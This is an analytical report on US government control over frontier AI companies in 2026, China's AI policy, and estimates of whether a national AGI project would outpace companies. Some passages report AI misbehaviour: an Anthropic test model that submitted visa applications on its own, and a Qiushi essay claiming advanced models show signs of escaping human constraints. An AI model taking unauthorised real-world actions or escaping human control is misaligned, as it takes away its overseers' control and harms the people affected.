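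Officials then began to decide which companies and agencies could get early access to the newest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

The administration completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the framework, that it covers only closed models with the strongest hacking abilities. In practice it applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. American models whose weights anyone can download are exempt. This is an odd gap in a security policy, because nobody can recall weights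 once thousands of people have copied them, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, the day he renamed AI, Trump also announced an accord with the heads of AI companies. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement under which the industry would in effect police itself. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests nobody can enforce it in court. According to Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

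Chief executives of AI companies signed the accord, but Microsoft, Amazon and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not, according to The Next Web. Those three companies account for about two thirds of what the five largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. Microsoft and Amazon also rent computing power to other AI companies, so an accord without them leaves out much of the industry's infrastructure.

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its four leaders already had other jobs:

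- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and antitrust law.
- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) adds that the force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyberattacks, biological risks and keeping models under control. According to the White House, no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

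The force's leaders did make one demand, warning companies that they would not tolerate late reports when models misbehave or hackers break in. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael, who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a threat, is building the system companies will use to report such incidents. The system could give the government its best information yet about what happens inside frontier companies. But unless a law protects companies that report their failures, a company may hesitate to report promptly to an official who has tried to blacklist it.

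### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and state secrets. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found, and say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

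In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that researchers should disclose such discoveries carefully but not slow down, because people in other countries or companies may find the same weaknesses.

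Earlier interventions concerned who could use a finished model, but the NSA's request concerned what companies may investigate and who may know the results. This is closer to the original Manhattan Project, which also began with voluntary secrecy. In 1940, two years before the Army took over, American physicists agreed among themselves to hold back papers on uranium. The NSA had to ask because no secrecy law clearly covers privately funded mathematics. Still, companies that have seen a model forced off the market may not feel free to refuse.

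### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the main argument that the government now licenses frontier models, in pieces for the center and the legal publication Lawfare. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that together the steps amount to one. Officials set the standards a model must meet, influence who gets it first and decide when the public can have it. The export controls on Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused to cooperate.

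In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also criticizes the framework's secrecy. Conner notes that because the framework is unpublished, it is unclear which models are covered, or whether a company that joins can still share its models with foreign governments. Conner worries that a president could use the system to delay a critic's product, or to give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election.

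The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* repeats the order's statement that it creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement, and describes the framework as a partnership with industry. The statement about requirements is legally correct, since a company that skipped the review would not be breaking any rule in the order.

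But the order is backed by export controls, which are the penalty for refusing. The Commerce Department can impose them within days, and companies can hardly challenge them. Executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if someone found a security problem later. Some people on the right agree with Conner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". That is a fair description of what happens when OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Google want to release their most capable models.

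However, the government's control covers only the release of models, not their development. Apart from limits on foreign staff, a company can train any model it likes and use it in its own research without asking permission. Anthropic hopes to build more powerful AI by having its models do the research, and most of that work would happen before any release. The government might therefore first see such a system when its developer was already using it to build the next one.

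### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

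| Proposal | Control it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations and the power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability when a model's unintended actions harm outsiders, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

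Schiff's bill would put into law roughly what Conner says already exists. The government would then have to follow a statute that companies could read in advance and ask a court to interpret, so its power might be firmer but harder to use arbitrarily. Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly cover the pace of development as well as releases, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

Any bill that has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", so he would probably not sign any of the three bills.

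### The distance from a national project

Convergence Analysis was right about the general direction. Government control grew in response to security fears, officials used the powers they already had, and the companies stayed in private hands despite proposals for public ownership stakes. Its account of control accumulating gradually fits less well, because Lin struck down the harshest measures against Anthropic, the Commerce Department reversed its export controls within three weeks, and the accord has no legal force. A new administration could drop most of what remains without Congress's approval.

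Almost all of the government's control over AI companies is power to restrict them. Officials can keep a model from some users, delay its release or refuse to buy it. No federal official, including the head of the Genesis Mission, can direct OpenAI or Google as General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project's contractors.

Security is where the government has moved closest to the proposals for a national project. The Congressional Research Service reports that on June 5 Trump ordered defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with companies to protect data centres and advanced AI. This work could begin without a merger or a new law, though Gladstone AI wanted far more, including new sites and vetted staff.

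The quickest way to go further would be a DX-rated order for computing power under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers would have to fill the government's order first, but only Congress could fund an order large enough to build AGI.

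## Is China running a state programme to build AGI?

No public evidence shows that the Chinese state has a programme to build AGI, though the main argument for an American crash programme is that China is racing to build it. Chinese policy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI and release strong models, but they have far less money and fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. The known Chinese effort that most resembles the Manhattan Project aims to build chip-making machines.

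### The evidence behind the commission's recommendation

When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its report in November 2024, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI, searched the report for evidence of this and, like Dean Ball, found that the report mentioned AGI only where it recommended an American programme. The commission did document that China wants to lead the world in AI and protect its industry from American restrictions, but a government can want both without trying to build AGI.

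In a 2017 plan, China announced that it wanted to lead in AI by 2030. Lovely pointed out that the plan also set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry. That is about $150 billion, less than Alphabet alone expects to invest in 2026. He took the target as a sign that Chinese planners had ordinary industrial growth in mind. He also found basic mistakes in the commission's report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The mistakes suggest that nobody with technical knowledge of AI checked the text, though they do not make the recommendation wrong.

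Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

The commission's defenders rely little on proof of a Chinese programme. Michael Kuiken wanted the United States to act without waiting for it, and told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". Randall Schriver added that DeepSeek's success had come at a helpful moment, because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. But a hedge fund, not the state, had financed DeepSeek. Its success showed that Chinese engineers could get close to the best American models, which matters for judging how safe the American lead is, but it did not show what the Chinese government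 was trying to do.

Lovely's criticism has limits too. He did not rule out that China was racing, and a plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what its leaders want now. More recent documents are better evidence.

### What Chinese policy asks for

China's main AI policy is the "AI Plus" plan, which its cabinet, the State Council, issued in August 2025. The plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, calls for AI in science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. It sets a target of more than 70% "penetration" for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration.

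None of these targets is AGI, but the plan supports research on new kinds of models, more efficient training and very large computing clusters, which would help anyone who wanted to build AGI. These measures are a small part of the plan, which also covers farm machinery, care for the elderly and carbon trading.

The plan includes a promise of more state money but no amount. For scale, a national chip fund set up in May 2024 has 344 billion yuan of registered capital, and a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan. Together they have about $60 billion to invest over several years, most of it in the chip industry. That is not much more than Alphabet's capital expenditure in a single quarter.

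The government also coordinates computing power. Its "East-West Compute Transfer" scheme places data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper, and the AI Plus plan would connect them more closely in a national network. This arrangement suits companies and agencies that want to use AI, but large training runs are easier when the chips are close together, so a network of distant sites would not be the first choice for a crash programme.

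Officials had the same priorities in November 2026. At a briefing on November 3, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that practical applications should drive technical innovation. Caijing's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* (2026) lists the uses of AI that Wang wanted to develop first, including mining, work at height and disaster relief.

Wang also promised faster work on AI legislation, with safety standards for every stage from development to use. Developers and operators would have to manage risks more strictly and report incidents and vulnerabilities. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes" for trying out products under lighter rules. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no single national law on AI, so these plans were not yet binding.

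Chinese leaders sometimes use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as chatbots. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to its development. Beijing's city government has backed an institute for "general artificial intelligence" since 2020. Public money therefore supports some research towards AGI in China, as it does in many countries. A national project would also have to concentrate chips and leading researchers on that goal, and no published policy does this.

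### A warning in the party's journal

On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published its bluntest warning about AI. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026) says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage in an excerpt on November 27.

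*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress.

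The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay, following sentences on faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan devotes more space to the lack of computing power in poor countries and to American export controls, and blames those controls for dividing the world's AI industry. The essay's recommendations are mild and do not include slowing down. Qing Yuan recommends that countries set firm safety limits and keep AI under human control, but also leave industry room to experiment, and that they begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

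A government that publishes such a warning may still be building AGI in secret, just as American executives warn about the dangers of the systems they sell. But the essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials are unaware of the danger. It would also be a strange thing to publish if the government were preparing the party for a programme to reach AGI first.

### What Chinese companies want

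The heads of Chinese AI companies speak much more like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that superintelligence was the final goal. According to a post by jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's overall impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception, unless it was mainly marketing.

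The companies that hold these goals compete with one another for customers, staff and chips. Several also publish their model weights, which even American rivals can use, and the AI Plus plan encourages them to do so. A state that wanted to reach AGI first and keep it to itself would have good reason to discourage publication.

However, Chinese companies are less independent of the state than American ones. Chinese law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services, and no Chinese company could fight the government in court as Anthropic has fought the Pentagon. If Alibaba built AGI, the Communist Party could probably take control of it quickly. The fact that the state did not start the project may therefore matter little to Americans worried about who ends up with AGI. It matters more for estimating how soon China could build AGI, because companies that pay for their own research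 have limited budgets.

Alibaba invested 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, 60% more than a year earlier. The company's reasons include faster expansion of its computing capacity and higher component prices, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Tencent spent 65.1 billion yuan (about $9.7 billion), according to Wang's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, does not publish full accounts, but it reportedly planned to invest about 160 billion yuan in all of 2026.

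Alibaba and Tencent together invested about $17 billion in the quarter, and Alphabet alone invested three times as much. The four largest American spenders together average over $180 billion a quarter in 2026, more than ten times the two Chinese companies' total. Adding one quarter's share of ByteDance's reported plan would raise the Chinese total to about an eighth of the American one.

Alibaba can hardly spend much faster without help. In February 2025 it promised to invest more than 380 billion yuan (about $57 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and it spent nearly a third of that sum in the second and third quarters of 2026. Rao (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, reports that Alibaba's free cash flow for the third quarter was minus 34.5 billion yuan, and that the company had sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI. Wu expects the heaviest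 spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028, but he warned that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity because governments were changing their rules on access to chips.

### How far behind are they?

The gap between Chinese and American AI is smallest in the models themselves. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth of 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. *从技术变革到全球治理*, by the Chinese commentator Zhou (2026), cites this ranking as evidence that the gap is closing. Zhou also notes that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of finding security flaws. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro all have downloadable weights and cost a fraction of what comparable American models do.

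These results are a few months old, and a single test can overstate a model's ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger systems and have better ones they have not released. Overall, the best Chinese models seem to be some months behind the best public American ones, which is close enough for China to catch up if American progress stalled.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI surveyed large AI clusters up to early 2025 and found that about 75% of the computing power it could identify was in the United States and 15% was in China. The survey missed many clusters, especially Chinese ones, so the true shares are uncertain. The spending figures for 2026 suggest that China has not closed the gap since. Chinese companies also cannot freely buy the best chips, so they may get less computing power for the same money. On November 16, 2026, the US government said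 it would restrict their access further.

Export controls have given Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips. These companies used to train models on foreign chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run the finished models. Wang reports that Alibaba is now training its next Qwen model on chips from its own design unit, T-Head, which plans in early 2027 to start mass-producing a chip three times as powerful. Training on Chinese chips would weaken American leverage if the chips work well and factories can make enough of them. Alibaba expects its cloud revenue to grow by 30–45% in the next financial year, down from earlier guidance of 50%, which suggests that supply is still a problem.

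### The dispute over distillation

Part of the reason Chinese models are so good for their computing budgets may be distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In its basic form it takes three steps:

1. Developers send a strong "teacher" model many questions or tasks.
2. They collect its answers and discard the bad ones.
3. They train a cheaper "student" model to produce similar answers.

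The student model learns from finished solutions, so its developers need less computing power than they would to discover those solutions by trial and error. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to improve one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

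Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026) found distillation in wide use after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records. The technique is common elsewhere and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm promise.

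Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it is one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody outside the companies can measure its share, and both sides have an interest in the answer they give. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a model trained this way still needs a lot of computing power.

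American developers also borrow from Chinese companies by building products on their open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). The Chinese companies, however, published those weights for others to use.

If Washington is right about distillation, the practice weakens the claim that China is about to win a race to AGI. A company that learns mostly from American models can follow closely behind them but needs something else to overtake them. Distillation would also mean that a faster American programme could speed up Chinese development, unless the programme kept its models from the public. The records Reuters reviewed fit the AI Plus plan better than a race. Government documents encourage distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for factories, but do not instruct companies to copy American models.

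### A crash programme for chip-making machines

The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and it cannot sell them to China. Reuters first reported in December 2025 (Abdullahi, 2025, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*) that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine.

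StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*, which draws on Reuters, describes the prototype as the product of a six-year government effort. Former ASML engineers worked out how the company's machines operate, and the team used parts from older machines bought second-hand. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. State media have identified Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of President Xi Jinping, as the head of the wider chip strategy. People with knowledge of the project compared it to the Manhattan Project.

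The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. It must also direct the light with extremely precise mirrors, and Chinese suppliers struggle to match the ones Western companies make. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but Asia Times reports that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even then, the project would not change the balance in AI until a factory could make chips reliably and in large numbers.

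Compared feature by feature, this project is much closer to the wartime one than anything known about Chinese work on AGI.

| Feature of the Manhattan Project | EUV project | Chinese work on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| State initiative | The government started it and set a target date | Companies chose the goal; the state supports AI in general |
| Pooled resources | Huawei coordinates companies and institutes | Companies compete for chips, staff and customers |
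| Scale | Thousands of engineers; cost unknown | About $17 billion a quarter at Alibaba and Tencent, for all purposes |
| Secrecy | A guarded laboratory, unknown to the public for years | Several leading companies publish their weights |
| A race against an enemy | An attempt to escape American-led export controls | Mostly commercial competition, with American and Chinese rivals |

In one respect, the EUV project is more like the Soviet bomb project than an AGI project would be. Its engineers know that the machine can work and have pieces of it to study, while AGI developers have no existing AGI to examine.

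The project also shows what the Chinese state does when it considers a technology vital and its companies cannot obtain it alone. The state has not publicly treated AGI this way, perhaps because its companies are already close behind, or because better chips would help with AGI and much else. China does not have to make AGI a goal now to pursue it seriously once it has the chips.

### What outsiders cannot see

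China's leaders kept the EUV project out of public view for years, so they might be able to do the same with an AGI project. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024), by a former senior China analyst at the Pentagon, describes the country as a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949. Outsiders cannot read the party leadership's internal decisions on AI or see most of what the armed forces buy. They do not know how many restricted chips smugglers have brought into China, or what models Chinese companies have trained but not released.

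A secret AGI project would be harder to hide than one machine in a laboratory, because its electricity use would probably reveal it, as it would in the United States. It would also need many advanced chips, which Chinese companies are already short of. And it would need many of the country's best AI researchers, who now publish papers and change employers fairly openly. A small project could avoid these problems, but it would have less computing power than Alibaba.

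If the Chinese state took over AGI development, the first sign might be that companies stopped publishing their research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. As of late 2026, Chinese AI companies were still publishing papers and giving away some of their best models.

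## Would a national project reach AGI sooner than the companies?

A national project could train a far larger model than any company has, but it might not reach AGI much sooner. Money would make little difference, because the companies already invest about three times what a programme on Apollo's scale would spend. Most of the gain would come from using many companies' chips to train one model. Pooling the chips of the five leading American developers would equal about ten months of normal growth in compute, and organising the project could take that long.

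### How Epoch AI arrived at two years

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a national project could complete by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as the Apollo program at its peak, and then use everything it had bought for a single run.

1. About 80% of the money pays for hardware, which comes to $195 billion a year.
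2. In 2025 a dollar's worth of hardware could do 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and this improves 1.3-fold each year. Three years of purchases therefore buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 ≈ 4 times as much as the first year's, or about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.
3. At full speed for 100 days, that hardware could do 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations.
4. In practice, chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. Berg and Ho assume 40% utilisation, which means that the chips do 40% of the work they could do in theory. This leaves 5.9 × 10²⁸.
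5. The speed in step 2 is for 16-bit numbers. Chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of the work. Doubling the total gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho also tried starting from chips instead of dollars. They extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and found that by the end of 2027 the United States would have computing power equal to 27 million H100 chips. They thought these could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, but that is too high on their own assumptions. With the H100's rated 8-bit speed, which appears in the method note for *Largest AI Data Center*, and 40% utilisation, the result is:

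27 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁹

The difference hardly affects their conclusion, because their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3. If the largest training runs had kept growing fourfold a year after Grok 3 came out in early 2025, a company would have reached that size in the second half of 2029. A national project that reached it by the end of 2027 would be a little under two years ahead.

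Berg and Ho assumed that such a project would have money and political support, and they were not predicting or recommending one. They also warned that a war over Taiwan, one of the events that might cause the government to start a project, could cut off the project's supply of chips.

### The electricity it would need

Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the world's largest nuclear power station can produce. They started with the 10,200 watts that a server with eight H100s draws, added 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assumed that each year's chips would be 40% more efficient than the previous year's. They then multiplied the result by 0.4 to account for the 40% utilisation.

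That last step is hard to justify. A chip that is waiting for data does no useful arithmetic but still draws much of its full power, and a data centre needs enough supply for the moments when all its chips are busy. Without the reduction, the figure is:

7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 gigawatts

This may be slightly high, since chips rarely draw their maximum all the time, but it seems about right compared with real data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a rule of thumb that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one needs 1,400 watts, the same as Berg and Ho's figure before they applied the 40%. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At that rate, 27 million would need 29 gigawatts, or about 20 if the average chip were a year newer.

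Needing 18.5 gigawatts instead of 7.4 would change the plan for supplying electricity more than it would change the cost. Berg and Ho thought the new gas plants already due in 2027, with 8.8 gigawatts of capacity, could supply the whole run, but that is less than half of 18.5 gigawatts. Even their smaller run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 12 gigawatts. They also suggested expanding a site in Texas or Pennsylvania with electricity that the government requisitioned from nearby plants. This would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's if the run needed 7.4 gigawatts, and about 10% or 29% if it needed 18.5. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act also lapsed in 1953, so the government would need another legal basis for taking the electricity. At Berg and Ho's price, new plants for the whole 18.5 gigawatts would still cost only about $20 billion,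 but buyers wait several years for turbines.

Building a single giant site by the end of 2027 therefore looks unrealistic. A project that used chips where they are already installed and powered would need little new power. It would have to train one model across many distant data centres, which is possible but less efficient than training at a single site.

### What companies have built since

Apollo's peak share of GDP would equal about $255 billion a year today. The five biggest corporate spenders plan to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026, about $345 billion more than in 2025, so an Apollo-sized budget would add less than the companies' own increase in that one year. As long as chip factories are already selling all they can make, part of any extra money would go toward higher prices.

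The same $255 billion is much larger when compared with one laboratory's spending. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and by the third quarter Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A government that gave the whole sum to one developer could make it far larger than its rivals, but mostly by outbidding them for chips, which would slow them down.

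The country has probably also passed Berg and Ho's total for chips a year early. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, three times as much as a year before. So they sold about 13 million in 2025. New capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and 72% of the world's total has gone to the United States, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. If both patterns held through 2026, the American total at the end of the year is:

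(20 million + 2.5 × 13 million) × 72% ≈ 38 million

Some of these chips are not yet installed, but at least 27 million are probably running. Individual sites are growing too. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month by the end of 2027. In 100 days, that site could do about a sixth of the work of Berg and Ho's 27 million chips.

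Public money could matter more later in the decade. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, but they can do so only while other users still hold a large share of the chips. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the supply, they could keep expanding their compute fourfold a year only if global AI investment more than doubled every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Investors could hardly pay for that unless AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically, but a government could for a year or two. Double the 2027 figure, $2 trillion, is about 6% of US GDP, and the country spent over a third of its GDP on the Second World War at the war's peak. A government could also keep building after a crash in AI shares, when companies would have to stop.

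### What pooling alone would achieve

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence division 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Together they used 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and at that pace one company needs about ten months to grow 3.5-fold. Berg and Ho estimate a slightly larger gain from pooling the companies' compute, four to five times, which equals about a year of growth. The company estimates are rough, especially for DeepMind, whose figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

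The largest training run with a published estimate is OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how much computation larger groups of chips could do in 100 days, using Berg and Ho's assumptions of 40% utilisation and 8-bit numbers.

| Chips in the run | H100 equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 13 |
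| The five leading developers', end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 45 |
| All those running in the US, end of 2025 | about 11.5 million | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 84 |
| Berg and Ho's national project, end of 2027 | 27 million | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | about 200 |

OpenAI could have trained a model with about 13 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra on the chips it had nine months earlier, if it had stopped everything else. It chose to use those chips for experiments, smaller models and serving customers. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users.

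A national project would face the same choice on a larger scale. It could double the compute available for research by closing ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the public, but the revenue from those products helps pay for the chips. It would also have to deal mainly with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Much of that compute is used to run other companies' software or to choose which posts and advertisements people see, so taking all of it would interrupt services that have nothing to do with AGI.

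Counting everything in H100s also ignores the difficulty of using different kinds of chips together. The pool would include Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which need different software and connect to one another in different ways. Engineers would struggle to train one model across all three, so the project might have to give each type its own model or its own part of the research.

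Companies already pool some computing power by renting it from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's first Colossus data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic come to use most of the world's AI chips, merging their fleets could at most double the larger company's supply. A national project would then gain less from pooling each year, even as it became easier to organise.

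### Would a bigger training run mean AGI sooner?

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the compute for the largest training runs would keep growing four- to fivefold a year without any state project. The largest known run has grown much more slowly since, from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 to 9.4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra about 19 months later. At 4.3-fold a year, it would have reached 4 × 10²⁷. There may be larger runs that are not publicly known, because companies publish little and Epoch AI has no estimate for many of the newest models. But Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026) quotes the statement in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where a reply points out that the largest Claude models, such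 as Mythos, may have used more.

If a company now needed 3.6 years to grow from GPT-6 Astra to 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the historical rate, a national project that got there by the end of 2027 would be more than two years ahead. But the companies had the chips for larger runs and mostly did not want to do them. One reason is that a run too big for one data centre has to be split across several, which is less efficient. Another, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains, is that companies found they could get similar gains far more cheaply by giving an existing model further training in reasoning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the usual measure of how well a model predicts text does not reflect this later training, in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems.

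A lack of time can limit a project as much as a lack of chips. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it could not prepare the later training of such a large model quickly enough. It would have needed more experiments, or training data that it did not have. Some of these experiments must be run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last, and a government cannot shorten that sequence by buying more chips. Berg and Ho mention this problem themselves. Going from GPT-6 Astra to a run 200 times larger would probably require several runs of intermediate size, each lasting weeks or months, to find out what goes wrong.

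Better methods also contribute 60–80% of AI's progress, according to a rough guess in *My picture of the present in AI*, with the rest coming from more training compute and better data. If so, ten months of extra growth in compute would be worth only two to four months of overall progress. This probably underestimates the benefit of pooling, because researchers would use some of the extra chips to test new methods. With 3.5 times as many chips, they could test more ideas at once, but they would not find good ones 3.5 times as fast.

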